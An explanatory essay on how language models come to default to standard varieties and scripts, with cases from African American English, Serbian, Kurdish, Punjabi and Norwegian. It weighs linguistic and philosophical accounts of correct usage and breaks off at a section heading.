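# Whose usage counts when language models are aligned to communities that disagree about their language

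## The problem, and how a model comes to write one way and not another

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further so that their replies suit the people who use them, a process AI researchers call alignment. Whether a reply suits someone depends partly on its grammar, spelling and script. Members of many communities disagree over whether a form is correct, which dialect belongs in a business letter, and sometimes which alphabet to use. A model still has to write in some particular way, so somebody's usage serves as the target.

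In an example from *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user who buys theater tickets for a sister asks a chatbot for advice. The user describes the sister as someone "who keep dragging me to the movies", reports that the boss says "the budget been canceled this month", and ends with "Do y'all have any tips?" This is African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use. A second user sends the same request in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools, offices and publishers favor. The only differences are that the SAE version has *keeps*, *has been* and *you* where the AAE version has *keep*, *been* and *y'all*. AAE speakers can leave the *-s* off a third-person verb and can drop *has* before *been*. Kou and colleagues produced the AAE text by applying such rules to a standard original, so it illustrates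 the grammar but is not a sample of what any AAE speaker typed.

A model could answer both users in SAE. They would get the same text, which looks like equal treatment, but only one of them would get a reply in the variety they wrote in. The model could instead answer the first user in AAE, with a phrase such as "your sister, who keep dragging you". People similarly shift toward the speech of the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence, though they sometimes hold back on purpose. A model that does this may come across as friendly or as a caricature. Or the model could ask which variety the user would like. That leaves the choice with the user, but it adds a turn, and the model still has to pick a variety for the question itself. If it asks only people who write AAE, it also singles them out.

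In the American case one variety has the institutions behind it, and a developer who gives the matter no thought will probably end up with that one. Serbian has no such obvious candidate. Serbs write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, describes the two as in near-equal everyday use, with a fixed mapping that converts text from one to the other without changing its meaning. "Where is the nearest pharmacy?" is *Gde je najbliža apoteka?* or *Где је најближа апотека?*, letter for letter the same sentence. (A few words trip up automatic conversion out of Latin: *nj* normally corresponds to the single Cyrillic letter њ, but in *injekcija*, "injection", it stands for two.)

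Copying the user's script is a sensible rule, but it fails in many ordinary cases. Someone may type in Latin script because their phone opens on a Latin keyboard, even though they need a letter in Cyrillic. Someone who asks in English for a Serbian translation gives no cue about which script to use, but the model will still produce one or the other. A model's default is the variety or script it uses when the user hasn't specified one. Defaults matter because many users will never think to ask for anything else.

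### Varieties, standards and scripts

Linguists use *variety* for any distinguishable form of a language, from the whole of English down to the speeches of one politician. The word lets them avoid the often political argument over what counts as a dialect and what counts as a language. People disagree about whether Scots is a dialect of English or a separate language, but it is a variety either way, as Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*. They define a *dialect* as a variety associated with its users' social background, meaning their region, class, ethnicity or nation. A *register* is a variety associated with a situation, such as writing a text message or a job application. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. Many people who speak AAE at home use SAE for formal writing, so AAE in a message may reflect the writer's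 background, how casual the writer means to be, or both.

*Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026), whose title is South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?", draws on earlier sociolinguists for its idea of a *standard variety*. A standard holds across regions, people regard it as the best form of the language, and written norms set its rules. Other norms can have some of these features, but a standard differs because institutions enforce it. For example, a teacher may mark down an essay that breaks the rules, or an office may send back a form. The position of a standard therefore depends far more on schools and governments than on its grammar. People can also accept a standard as best without using it much. In South Tyrol, in northern Italy, about 300,000 people conduct most of their daily lives in German dialects, which they also write in informal messages.

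*Prestige* is the social standing that a variety gives its speakers. Standard varieties have a good deal of it, while a stigmatized variety such as AAE has little outside its own community. Inside the community, though, using AAE can signal belonging, and sounding too standard can count against a speaker. Prestige can also influence a model's training without anyone intending it, and researchers have begun to measure how.

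The people whose usage is at stake form a *speech community*, but linguists have never quite agreed on what that is. Some define it by shared ways of speaking, while others, drawing heavily on William Labov, define it by shared judgments about ways of speaking. Labov treated New York City as a single speech community although New Yorkers differed in whether they pronounced the *r* in words like *car*, because they largely agreed on which pronunciation sounded better. A developer who wants to follow "the community" would therefore follow what people say under the first definition and what they rate highly under the second. Most people also belong to several communities at once.

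A *script* is a set of characters, such as the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet. An *orthography* is a set of rules for spelling, capitals and punctuation when writing a particular language in a script. British and American English share a script and differ slightly in orthography. Linguists call the use of two scripts for one language *digraphia*. Serbian is an example, and it has settled spelling rules in both scripts. Many dialects have no agreed orthography, so their writers improvise, and even a developer who wants to train on such a dialect will find the same word spelled several ways.

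### How training settles on a way of writing

A chat model learns its way of writing in stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the sequence developers have built on since 2022, although their training methods now vary widely.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model processes a passage, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue by asking for the capital of Germany. It has learned the usage of its training text, or corpus. Grieve and colleagues argue that every corpus represents some variety of language, so a model trained on it is a model of that variety, even if nobody has identified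 which one. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines a corpus of 60 percent Wikipedia articles, 20 percent news and 20 percent social media posts. Changing these proportions would make a different sort of English the most likely continuation. In Serbian, the mix of scripts also matters. The software that splits text into tokens gives Latin and Cyrillic no tokens in common, so learning to predict text in one script doesn't directly train the model to predict the other.

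Developers filter web text when they prepare a training corpus. *AboutMe* (2024) names language identification and the removal of "low quality" text as common steps. In language identification, a classifier labels each document with a language, and the developers of an English-only model discard documents with any other label. A language variety without its own label is hard even to count. For this reason, Platzgummer and colleagues describe the ISO language codes, the international list of short labels for languages, as a gatekeeper.

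Quality filtering often relies on a classifier as well. Engineers give it examples of good text, typically Wikipedia, books and newswire, and it assigns high scores to documents that resemble them. "High-quality" has no settled definition, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes, and these filters can exclude the writing of communities missing from the examples. Letting some low-scoring documents through at random is a partial remedy. The engineers who chose Wikipedia may only have wanted to remove spam and broken pages, but their choice made edited, standard prose the target. According to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), nobody can build a corpus without adopting some *language ideology*, a term for the often unspoken beliefs that justify how a society uses language.

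In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the base model on example conversations, each with a request and a good answer. Early recipes used around ten thousand examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. Developers usually mask the requests, so the model reads them as context but isn't trained to predict them. A dataset could therefore hold thousands of requests in AAE and teach the model almost nothing about how to write AAE. If all the answers are in SAE, the model learns to answer AAE requests in SAE. The target at this stage is the usage of the people or models that wrote the answers. A developer who tries to include dialect speakers by collecting more of their requests will probably improve how well the model handles their messages but not change how it writes.

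*Preference pairs* come next. An annotator sees two replies to one request and marks the better one. Some interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers it, but training commonly uses only the choice itself. The preferred reply may still be poor. Both replies tend to come from the model in training or a close relative of it, because such pairs work best. If fine-tuning has left the model answering everyone in SAE, annotators will rarely have a reply in AAE to choose. When two replies do differ in dialect, they will often differ in other ways too, so the annotator's single choice combines judgments of accuracy, length, tone and grammar.

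Many annotators are professionals who work for data companies under detailed instructions that the company and the developer have agreed on. If the instructions ask for well-written replies but do not mention dialect, each annotator has to decide what counts as good writing, and may well use the standard they learned at school. Lambert lists as an open question whether such workers follow their instructions or their own values. Language models now do some of the labelling too, though outsiders do not know how much of it they do for the latest models. In those cases, the preferences come from a model that was itself trained through a similar process.

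Developers can use the pairs in two main ways. They can train a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from the pairs to score any reply, and then use *reinforcement learning*. In this step, the chat model writes several replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Or they can use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. With both methods, the pairs affect replies to requests that no annotator saw. A slight preference for standard grammar in the labels can therefore spread to conversations on any topic, and how far it spreads depends partly on the formula that turns divided votes into one score.

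Many training recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. A checker that tests only the final number gives the same reward in any dialect, so it does not correct a default set by earlier stages. Several 2026 recipes finish by training one model to match a group of specialist models, and it can pick up their writing habits along with their skills.

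A developer can also choose openly. OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document, the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains what may change in a version for a particular country. It describes locally relevant AI as speaking local languages "with local accents", and it allows localization to affect language or tone but never the substance or balance of the facts. That rule is fairly easy to follow in Serbian, because changing the script alters no fact, even if some readers take the choice of script as a statement. In dialect, the form of a reply is more clearly part of what it conveys. The phrase "local accents" also doesn't specify whose accent counts as local in a country with many. A company that builds a product on the model can settle some of these questions for its own users with a *system prompt*, an instruction that the model receives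 before the first message. The prompt could, for example, instruct the model to write all Serbian in Cyrillic.

### What people do, what they want, and who decides

Arguments about the right target easily mix questions that need different kinds of answers. Researchers can observe what people in a community do. They can count how often Serbian websites use each script, or how often AAE speakers leave off the *-s*, and careful researchers who count the same texts by the same rules should get about the same figures.

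Developers have to ask people how they want a model to write, because inferring it from how people write themselves is guesswork. Someone who writes African American English (AAE) to friends may want Standard American English from a chatbot drafting a cover letter, and may welcome AAE from a machine or find it insulting. Someone who types Serbian in Latin letters may prefer to read it in Cyrillic. Preference labels may not reveal what a community wants either, because they record which of two replies paid annotators chose, and those annotators may not belong to the community.

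A survey cannot establish who has the authority to decide which usage a model should follow. If seven in ten AAE speakers wanted replies in SAE, it would still be unclear whether they may choose for the other three or whether each user should choose individually. For Serbian, one could also ask whether a ministry or a language board has any say over a private company's chatbot. Kou and colleagues hold that the speakers of a variety should decide whether a model replies in it. Platzgummer and colleagues call the handling of non-standard varieties a political question first and a technical one second. Neither position covers what to do when the speakers disagree among themselves, and until they have some way of deciding, the choice falls to whoever assembles the training data.

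## What makes a usage correct: prescriptive and descriptive standards

A *descriptive norm* is a regularity in how people speak or write, or in what they accept from one another. A *prescriptive norm* is a rule for how people ought to speak or write. The clause "the budget been canceled" follows a descriptive norm of African American English (AAE) but breaks a prescriptive norm that American schools teach, so whether it is correct depends on which norm one applies.

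Prescriptive norms also change as usage changes. Critics objected when English speakers began saying *the house is being built* in the nineteenth century, but the construction is now standard. Writers have used *they* for a single person since the fourteenth century, though some authorities still resist it. *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination* (Curzan, Queen and colleagues, 2023) uses both examples to show that a standard changes even while people try to prevent it.

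### How a standard is made

A standard variety usually starts as the ordinary speech of some group. *Dialect, Language, Nation* (Haugen, 1966) describes four steps by which it becomes a standard. *Selection* is the choice of a variety as the model. *Codification* fixes its form in grammars, dictionaries and spelling rules, ideally with as little variation as possible, so that every word has one spelling and one pronunciation. *Elaboration* extends the variety to new uses such as law, science and government, ideally until it serves every purpose a society has. *Acceptance* means that people take up the standard, although Haugen thought a small, influential group of users could be enough to keep it alive.

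Selection has the most obvious winners and losers. Haugen wrote that choosing one group's speech favors that group, because its members gain prestige and "a headstart in the race for power and position". When Tuscan became the standard language of Italy, Italians came to regard Piedmontese as a mere dialect, even though it had its own long tradition of writing and grammatical study. Where no group will accept another's speech, planners can build a new norm by reconstructing a common ancestor of the dialects, going back to old texts, or combining the most widely used forms. Haugen warned that these methods easily give conflicting results. A developer who bases a model's writing on word frequencies in a corpus is in effect combining the most widely used forms, probably without considering the other methods.

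Haugen mostly had deliberate planning in mind. Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020), in a retrospective also titled *Dialect, language, nation*, add that a standard can arise as a by-product, and they call such standards *circumstantial* as opposed to *engineered*. One historian they cite attributes the growing uniformity of German spelling in the sixteenth century more to technical changes in printing than to grammarians. According to Curzan and colleagues, American broadcasters of the early and mid twentieth century settled on a roughly Midwestern way of speaking because it was neither Southern nor Northeastern. A chat model's default usage also looks circumstantial, since it comes partly from filters that engineers built to remove junk.

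Even a developer who decides to follow "the standard" may find several versions of it. In the eighteenth century, English writers debated setting up a language academy like France's but rejected the idea, largely because they associated it with French tyranny. American English instead has a loose network of editors, teachers, dictionary makers and columnists who disagree about points such as *different than*.

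In *Authority in Language* (1985), James and Lesley Milroy extended Haugen's model with steps for spreading a standard, maintaining it and teaching it as correct. Their main contribution, though, was to treat standardization as an ideology rooted in "intolerance of optional variability in language". When two forms serve the same purpose, people insist that one of them must be wrong. Rosina Lippi-Green gave the best-known definition of *standard language ideology* in *English with an Accent* (1997), as a bias toward an idealized, uniform spoken language that powerful institutions impose and maintain. People who hold this bias name writing as their model, but the speech they have in mind is mostly that of the upper middle class.

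"Idealized" is an important part of the definition. Curzan and colleagues observe that people often identify SAE by what it lacks, such as *ain't* or the Southern *might should*. A Southerner who says "We might should go to the beach today" means that the trip is probably a good idea but may not be feasible. SAE has no equally short way to say this, yet many listeners take the phrase as a sign of poor education.

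Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, hold that all varieties are equally capable of expression. Haugen likewise thought no language was inherently handicapped. But equally capable varieties can have unequal resources. A variety that nobody has yet used to write about tax law will have no agreed terms for the subject until someone coins them, and elaboration is the work of coining such terms.

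Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots now take part in the ideology by presenting standard varieties, above all SAE, as the normal way to write. They cite an experiment led by Fleisig on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. For each of eight non-standard varieties of English, the replies contained over 84 percent fewer of the variety's distinctive features than the messages did. For AAE and for Jamaican, Singaporean and Scottish English, the drop was over 96 percent. This is good evidence that standard varieties are the default. Smith and colleagues also claim that this default strengthens people's belief in one correct English, but they support the claim only indirectly, by pointing to American classrooms, where Black students feel pressure to adopt SAE, and to research showing that people trust automated output too readily. The effect is plausible, but confirming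 it would require measuring it in chatbot users.

Smith and colleagues see no clearly correct behavior for widely used commercial chatbots. They do not conclude that models should simply imitate the user, because imitation can produce stereotypes and help impostors, such as the Russian disinformation accounts that posed as Black people online.

### Agreeing on the best form without using it

Labov defined a speech community by shared judgments, or "participation in a set of shared norms", which helps explain why so many people endorse a standard that they do not speak. Wardhaugh's *Speech Communities* compares this definition with several others. John Lyons included everyone who uses a given language or dialect. Leonard Bloomfield defined the community as people who interact by means of speech. For John Gumperz, it was a group whose members have frequent contact with each other and weaker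 contact with outsiders, however many languages they use.

Lyons's definition puts New Yorkers and Londoners in the same community because both use English, but Labov's separates them because New Yorkers hear a pronounced *r* in *car* as prestigious, while the most prestigious accent in southern England omits it. Most of the Ngoni of Malawi have given up their ancestral language for that of a people they once conquered. They use the new language in ways carried over from Ngoni, and they consider these ways essential to remaining a separate people. A developer who sorted training text only by language would not identify them as a separate group.

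Labov's evidence came from a listening test reported in his dissertation, *The Social Stratification of English in New York City* (1964). He recorded five women reading the same passage aloud and played 22 sentences from the recordings, in mixed order, to more than a hundred native New Yorkers. He asked the listeners to imagine they were personnel managers at a large corporation. For each sentence, they marked the best job the speaker could hold, talking as she did, on a scale from television personality down to factory worker and "none of these". Each woman first read a sentence with none of the sounds under study. Labov could then compare the ratings of her later sentences with the rating of that one, which largely canceled out the effect of her voice.

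One later sentence was about chocolate milk and coffee cake, and several of the women read it with the raised New York vowel that people sometimes spell "cawfee". Labov found that between 73 and 100 percent of listeners in the middle and lower-middle part of his class scale consistently rated these readings no higher than the same women's neutral sentences. The classes that marked the vowel down most reliably were also among its most frequent users in casual speech, and they corrected it most when they read aloud.

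The pronounced *r* gave a similar result. According to *Social dialectology*, a university teaching handout, upper-middle-class listeners and people under 40 all judged it better, even though they did not use it consistently themselves. Labov (2006), in *Self-evaluation and linguistic security*, also found little connection between how New Yorkers described their own pronunciation and how they spoke. They were honestly reporting what they considered correct. Labov proposed that speakers hear the norm they are aiming at instead of the sound they make. A developer who surveys people about how they write may therefore learn how they think they should write rather than how they do.

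People might not adopt a form they admire for several ordinary reasons. Habits of speech are hard to change after childhood. People also tend to talk like those they see every day, and someone who starts to talk like an executive may sound strange to friends and family. And if everybody used a form, it would no longer mark anyone as high in status.

Labov concluded that a common set of norms unified the city, but his own figures suggest a looser unity. In the three lowest classes, only 13 to 37 percent of listeners showed the negative reaction to "cawfee", and the number of people in each class was small. Listeners judged which speech suits which job, and a person can know what employers reward without thinking it better in any other way. Labov acknowledged that he had measured reactions to prestige and stigma, and that measuring loyalty to one's own group would need a different test.

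Prestige and standard status are also separate. Sandøy, writing about Norway, distinguishes cases in which a prestigious variety becomes the standard from cases in which a standard acquires prestige later. More people accept standards as best than use them, so Platzgummer and colleagues suggest that language models might reinforce everyday forms, if those are what people mostly write. That would require everyday writing to survive the filtering of training data and the later stages of training.

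### What philosophers have meant by "correct"

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analyzed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which each person wants to do what the others do and more than one choice would work. French drivers keep right because they expect other drivers to, and would keep left if everyone else did. Lewis added that the members of the group must know this about one another. Spelling fits this account well. *Color* is correct in American English because American writers and readers expect it of each other, and no academy has to prescribe it.

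On this view, correctness is relative to a population, and it is unclear which population a chatbot with users in every country belongs to. Lewis's account also explains intelligibility better than it explains stigma. Readers understand "my sister keep dragging me to the movies", so the missing *-s* causes no failure of coordination, but a teacher may still mark it wrong.

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) gives experts a larger role. Burge imagined a patient who tells a doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argued that the patient had been using the word with its ordinary meaning all along, and so had a false belief about arthritis. What he meant depended partly on his community, including people who understood the disease better than he did. It follows that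 people can misapply a word they use every day.

Deferring to experts works well for medical and legal terms but is harder to extend to grammar. Burge's patient willingly defers to a doctor who knows about joints. An editor who changes *been canceled* to *has been canceled* knows what SAE requires, which is useful only to a writer who wants to produce SAE. Many speakers of stigmatized varieties do accept that their grammar is wrong, but if they accept this because schools have penalized them for their grammar, their deference is weak evidence that the editor knows better.

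Renate Bartsch argues in *Norms of Language* (1987) that correctness exists in social practice. A group has a norm when its members treat some speakers or texts as models, correct departures from them, and regard the correction as legitimate. A teacher who marks errors and a friend who mocks someone for sounding too formal can both be enforcing norms, and one person can be subject to both. Bartsch places such norms under a higher one, that people should express themselves so that others can understand what they intend. A rule that hinders understanding can therefore be criticized even if everybody enforces it.

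Developers can use Bartsch's account to identify which norms are in force among which people, though it gives less help in choosing between them. The account also shows that a chatbot is in an odd position, because annotators correct its replies, while users may take those replies as models for their own writing and many ask it to correct what they have written. The chatbot could therefore pass annotators' biases on to users as corrections.

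David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) examines disputes that continue after both sides agree on the facts. In one of their examples, two people argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Plunkett and Sundell argue that each side is using the word *athlete* as it thinks people should use it, and so promoting that use. They call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. Such disputes can matter a good deal because people attach consequences to words. In an argument over whether some treatment of prisoners is torture, for instance, the answer may determine whether it is allowed.

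"That isn't correct English" often works the same way. Two people can agree about who says *the budget been canceled*, how regular the pattern is, and how employers react to it, and still disagree over whether to call it correct. They are arguing about whether anyone should lose marks or a job for using it. Many would reject this description because they think they are stating a fact about English. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers need not be aware that they are negotiating. Some disputes are about facts, though. A person who thinks AAE speakers drop words at random is mistaken, as a grammar of AAE would show.

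### Can a model just copy usage?

Linguists describe how people talk and decline to rank the results. It is tempting to infer that a model should do likewise and copy what people write. But the premise is about what linguists do, and the conclusion is about what a model ought to do. David Hume made the classic objection to moving from *is* to *ought* in this way. (He was no neutral observer of usage himself. In 1752 he condemned the Scotticisms of his fellow Scots as unfit for polite conversation, as Lane, Costa and De Korne, in *Standardizing Minority Languages*, recall.)

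A further premise could connect word frequencies to how a model should write, for example that it should write in whatever way most of its readers find familiar. That view is respectable, but it concerns what models are for, and no count of word frequencies supports it. The count is also ambiguous until someone specifies whose usage matters and on what occasions.

Models can copy usage in different senses and behave very differently as a result. Suppose that a tenth of a chatbot's users belong to a community whose members choose a certain form 80 percent of the time, and that nobody else uses that form. If everyone writes equally often, the form accounts for 8 percent of cases overall. A model that always chose the most common form would never produce it. A model that matched the overall frequency would produce it in 8 percent of its replies to all users, though nine in ten of them never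 use it themselves. A model that matched each user's community would produce it 80 percent of the time for that community and never for anyone else.

Usage depends on the occasion as much as on the group. If an AAE speaker switches to SAE in job applications, which form is more frequent depends on which texts one counts. People also write things that they themselves consider mistakes. Most writers sometimes type *their* for *there* and correct it when they notice. Linguists describing their usage have to treat this as a slip, so they already rely on what speakers accept as well as what speakers produce.

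A dispute over the word *delve* shows the uses and limits of word-frequency data. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that seeing the word in an unsolicited email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. A *Guardian* article suggested that ChatGPT had learned the word from workers in Africa, because *delve* was more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a large corpus of online news and found that *delve into* was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the leaders.

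Ugwuanyi takes this to show that ideology led people to blame Nigerian English. The corpus is evidence against treating *delve* as distinctively Nigerian, but it is weaker evidence against the article, which compared Nigeria only with England and the United States and was about business writing, not news. No corpus could show whether *delve* is a good word for an email. Several people who answered Graham said they had learned such words at school for formal writing, and asked why American habits should be the standard.

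The same data raise a problem for anyone who wants models to follow current usage. From 2018 to 2022, *delve into* appeared fewer than 1.7 times per million words. In 2023, as AI writing tools spread, it rose to 4.68. Ugwuanyi says only that the increase is consistent with the tools having amplified a pattern already present in formal writing. If so, a developer who matches a new model to news text from 2023 is partly matching it to the output of older models.

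In *Verbal Hygiene* (1995), Deborah Cameron questions the idea that usage exists apart from judgments about it. Speakers correct themselves, tease one another's accents and argue over words, and she regards all this as part of using a language. A linguist who tells the public to leave language alone is also telling people how to treat language. If Cameron is right, a developer who copies usage still takes a side, because that usage reflects earlier judgments about what sounds educated, friendly or rude.

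Descriptive evidence can still rule out some arguments for a prescriptive standard. It shows that African American English has consistent rules, which refutes the claim that its speakers are careless or illogical. People who want a model to answer in Standard American English therefore need a better reason than that claim.

### The case for a codified standard

A better reason for having a standard is that it lets people from distant regions read the same text. Haugen compared differences between speakers to noise on a communication channel, and a shared code removes that noise. How much this matters depends on how much the varieties differ. A reader from Hamburg may struggle to follow a message in South Tyrolean dialect, while few readers of SAE would have trouble with a missing *-s*.

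A standard also gives people access to institutions. Courts, universities and employers expect it, so a person writing to one of them is better off using it, whatever they think of the expectation. People studying a language from abroad need a stable answer to how a word is spelled, which a dictionary provides. Written rules make a model's behavior easier to check, because a user can look up the rule and complain if the model breaks it.

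A standard can help speakers of a minority language gain rights. Lane and colleagues report that campaigners often see a standard as emancipatory because it helps them bring the language into schools and public life and have others recognize it as a language at all. This complicates the view that standards are only instruments of the powerful, since people with little power also work hard to create them.

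The usual reply is that these benefits go disproportionately to people who already speak something close to the standard. A child who grows up with it at home doesn't have to spend years learning it, as other children do. Curzan and colleagues know of university teachers who lower the grade of any paper with more than three errors per page, a limit that is easier to meet for students who grew up with the standard. Knowing the standard helps people enter institutions because those institutions require it.

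Standards for minority languages can create the same problem on a smaller scale. Lane and colleagues describe a "double stigma", in which speakers whose language already ranks below the national one may also fall short of the new standard for their own language. Some researchers in their volume think this is avoidable, and see isiXhosa, a South African language, as a possible case of a standard that admits a diversity of voices.

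A standard benefits some people more than others, but this is a stronger argument against penalizing other varieties than against having a standard. Learners and job applicants need access to the standard, and they would lose nothing if their neighbors could write to a chatbot in dialect and be answered in it. It is harder to say which variety a model should use when the user has expressed no preference, because the model still has to follow somebody's norm.

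### Four candidate authorities

One possible authority on correct usage is the institution that codifies the language. It publishes its rules, so a developer can apply them consistently. Such institutions can also change how people write. Joseph and colleagues describe how the Netherlands introduced an official spelling and grammar for its schools around 1800, and the new spelling spread fairly well. But many languages have no such institution, and some, such as Norwegian and Kurdish, have more than one standard. An institution that codifies the standard also offers no useful guidance on how to write a dialect, so a developer who follows only codified rules will never have a reason to answer in African American English (AAE).

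Following the majority is appealing because it counts everyone equally, and on Lewis's account widely shared expectations make a usage correct. But which usage has a majority depends on the population being counted. Speakers of African American English are a minority in the United States and a majority in some neighborhoods. Worldwide, people who learned English as a second language outnumber native speakers, so American usage might be in the minority among all users of English. Web text is also a poor measure of majority usage, because it overrepresents people who publish a great deal and omits those who mostly talk.

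People have long treated prestigious speakers as models of correct usage. The linguist Ulrich Ammon wrote that literary authors, codifiers, teachers and language experts all help set a standard, and that most people look to them for guidance. Labov's New Yorkers seem to accept this authority willingly when they rate their own vowels poorly. But the kind of speech that has prestige can change within a lifetime. By Labov's account, the pronounced *r* became a dominant feature of prestigious speech in New York only from the 1930s on. Communities also differ over who has prestige, and a speaker whom an employer admires may sound false at home. A developer who follows prestigious speakers therefore has to decide which community's judgment of prestige to use.

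The last option is to follow the usage of the person addressed. Sociolinguists already see technology moving this way. Platzgummer and colleagues cite Helen Kelly-Holmes's term *idiolingualism* for the current period of the internet, in which companies tailor language to individuals on a massive scale. Following the user avoids settling what a whole community wants, and it fits Bartsch's higher norm because the user has to understand the reply. It suits grammar and spelling better than the meanings of words. A patient who thinks that arthritis can spread to the thigh needs to hear otherwise, even from a chatbot that adopts his dialect. Much of what people ask a chatbot to write is also for somebody else. When a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord, the landlord will read it and judge the tenant by it.

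## Languages with more than one accepted script or spelling

A dictionary settles most English spellings, but some other languages have two or more accepted ways to write the same word, sometimes in different alphabets. A developer who wants to follow the codified standard then has to choose between standards, and one who prefers to follow prestigious writers may find that they disagree about which to use. How much trouble a wrong guess causes the reader depends on the language.

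### Serbian, Kurdish, Punjabi and Norwegian

Serbian is the best-known case of digraphia. Serbs use both Cyrillic and Latin letters and can read a reply in either, so a wrong guess about the script does little harm. But the choice of script can still have meaning. Serbian and Croatian are mutually intelligible, and Croats write mostly in Latin letters, so Cyrillic marks a text as Serbian. Cyrillic is also a theme of Serbian nationalist discourse. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study of that discourse when noting that scripts have political connotations. Some Serbs may take a reply in Latin letters as a sign that Cyrillic is declining, while others may attach no meaning to the script.

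The alphabet Kurds use depends mostly on the variety they speak and the state they live in. Asadpour (2026), in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, reports that speakers of Central Kurdish, or Sorani, use a modified Arabic script, while speakers of Northern Kurdish, or Kurmanji, use a Latin alphabet in Turkey and Syria and Arabic script in Iraq. Kurds in the former Soviet republics have historically used Cyrillic. Readers can therefore tell a good deal about where a writer comes from by the script. Asadpour calls these "parallel standards" and adds that no institution has the authority to rank them.

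Kurds also disagree about spelling within a script. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (2022) dates the codification of the Sorani alphabet to the 1920s, but *A Rule-based Kurdish Text Transliteration System* (2018) describes a debate over orthography that was still open. The 2018 paper encourages researchers to use a particular Latin orthography because it is unambiguous, which is a good reason for a programmer but gives no weight to the alphabet that Sorani readers know.

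Punjabi is written in different scripts on either side of the border between India and Pakistan. *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) counts about 50 million users of the Gurmukhi script in Indian Punjab and 60 million users of Shahmukhi, a form of the Perso-Arabic script, in Pakistani Punjab. Another 15 million, mostly in the diaspora or online, write Punjabi in Latin letters. Gurmukhi has Sikh associations and Shahmukhi has Islamic ones. Being literate in one script does not mean being literate in the others, so a reply in the wrong one may be useless to the person who receives it. Two native speakers wrote the questions for a Punjabi test described in a companion paper, *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026), and neither was fluent in all three scripts. Geography mostly settles which script suits whom, so the more likely complaint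 is that a product labeled "Punjabi" works properly in only one of them.

Norwegian has one alphabet but two official written standards. Bokmål developed from the Danish that Norwegians wrote under Danish rule, while Ivar Aasen built the forerunner of Nynorsk from rural dialects in the nineteenth century. Writing Nynorsk can signal attachment to a region and its speech, and Norwegians have long argued over whether pupils who write one standard should have to learn the other. *NorEval* (2025), a set of tests for Norwegian language models, estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the population uses Nynorsk, especially in the west, and reports that national legislation requires at least 25 percent of written public service information to be in Nynorsk. That minimum is roughly twice the share of users, so the law protects the smaller standard rather than mirroring usage. A developer could adopt a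 similar quota, though private chatbots are not required to have one.

### Where software fixes the choice

Most developers settle on Latin or Cyrillic through a series of smaller decisions, often made by people working on something else, rather than through one deliberate choice. The first of these decisions concerns language identification. Classifiers often label documents with both a language and a script, and the labels can also treat one variety as the whole language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a large training set of machine-translated text, lists Albanian under a code for the whole language, but a collection it is compared with uses *als_Latn*, meaning Tosk Albanian in Latin script. In practice both labels refer to the same written standard, which is based on Tosk. Writing in Gheg, the other main variety, has no obvious place under *als_Latn*.

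Some text has no matching label in a language classifier. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a model had switched scripts, but the classifier GlotLID did not cover the Latin-letter versions of all their languages, so they checked which alphabet the characters belonged to instead. That works when the language is already known, but someone sorting billions of web pages doesn't have that information and may discard Greek in Latin letters or file it under another language.

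A filtered training corpus can contain far more text in one of a language's scripts than in the other. Crimean Tatars use both Latin and Cyrillic. *TUMLU* (2025), a test of language understanding for Turkic languages, found that FineWeb 2, a large public training corpus, has 21.4 million words of Crimean Tatar in Latin script and 1.9 million in Cyrillic. *TUMLU* also tested three models on the same questions in both alphabets, and all three did better in Latin. The word counts depend on both what people publish online and what filters remove, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from filtering.

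Machine translation can add text in a neglected variety, but it does not supply everything that native writers would. *MultiSynt/MT* reports that, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, models trained on text written by Norwegians did better on idioms and local quiz questions than models trained on translations.

Developers often normalize spelling, replacing variant forms with a single one. Much of this is routine. Arabic-script letters that look alike can have different computer codes, for example, and a program should treat them as the same letter. *Towards Machine Translation for the Kurdish Language* (2020) describes such repairs, but also a change that takes a side in a disagreement between Kurdish writers. Sorani has two *r* sounds, and only the one that scholars transcribe as *ř* begins words. Some spelling conventions still use the plain letter at the start of words, and the researchers replaced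 it there with *ř* throughout their data.

### The Central Kurdish voices

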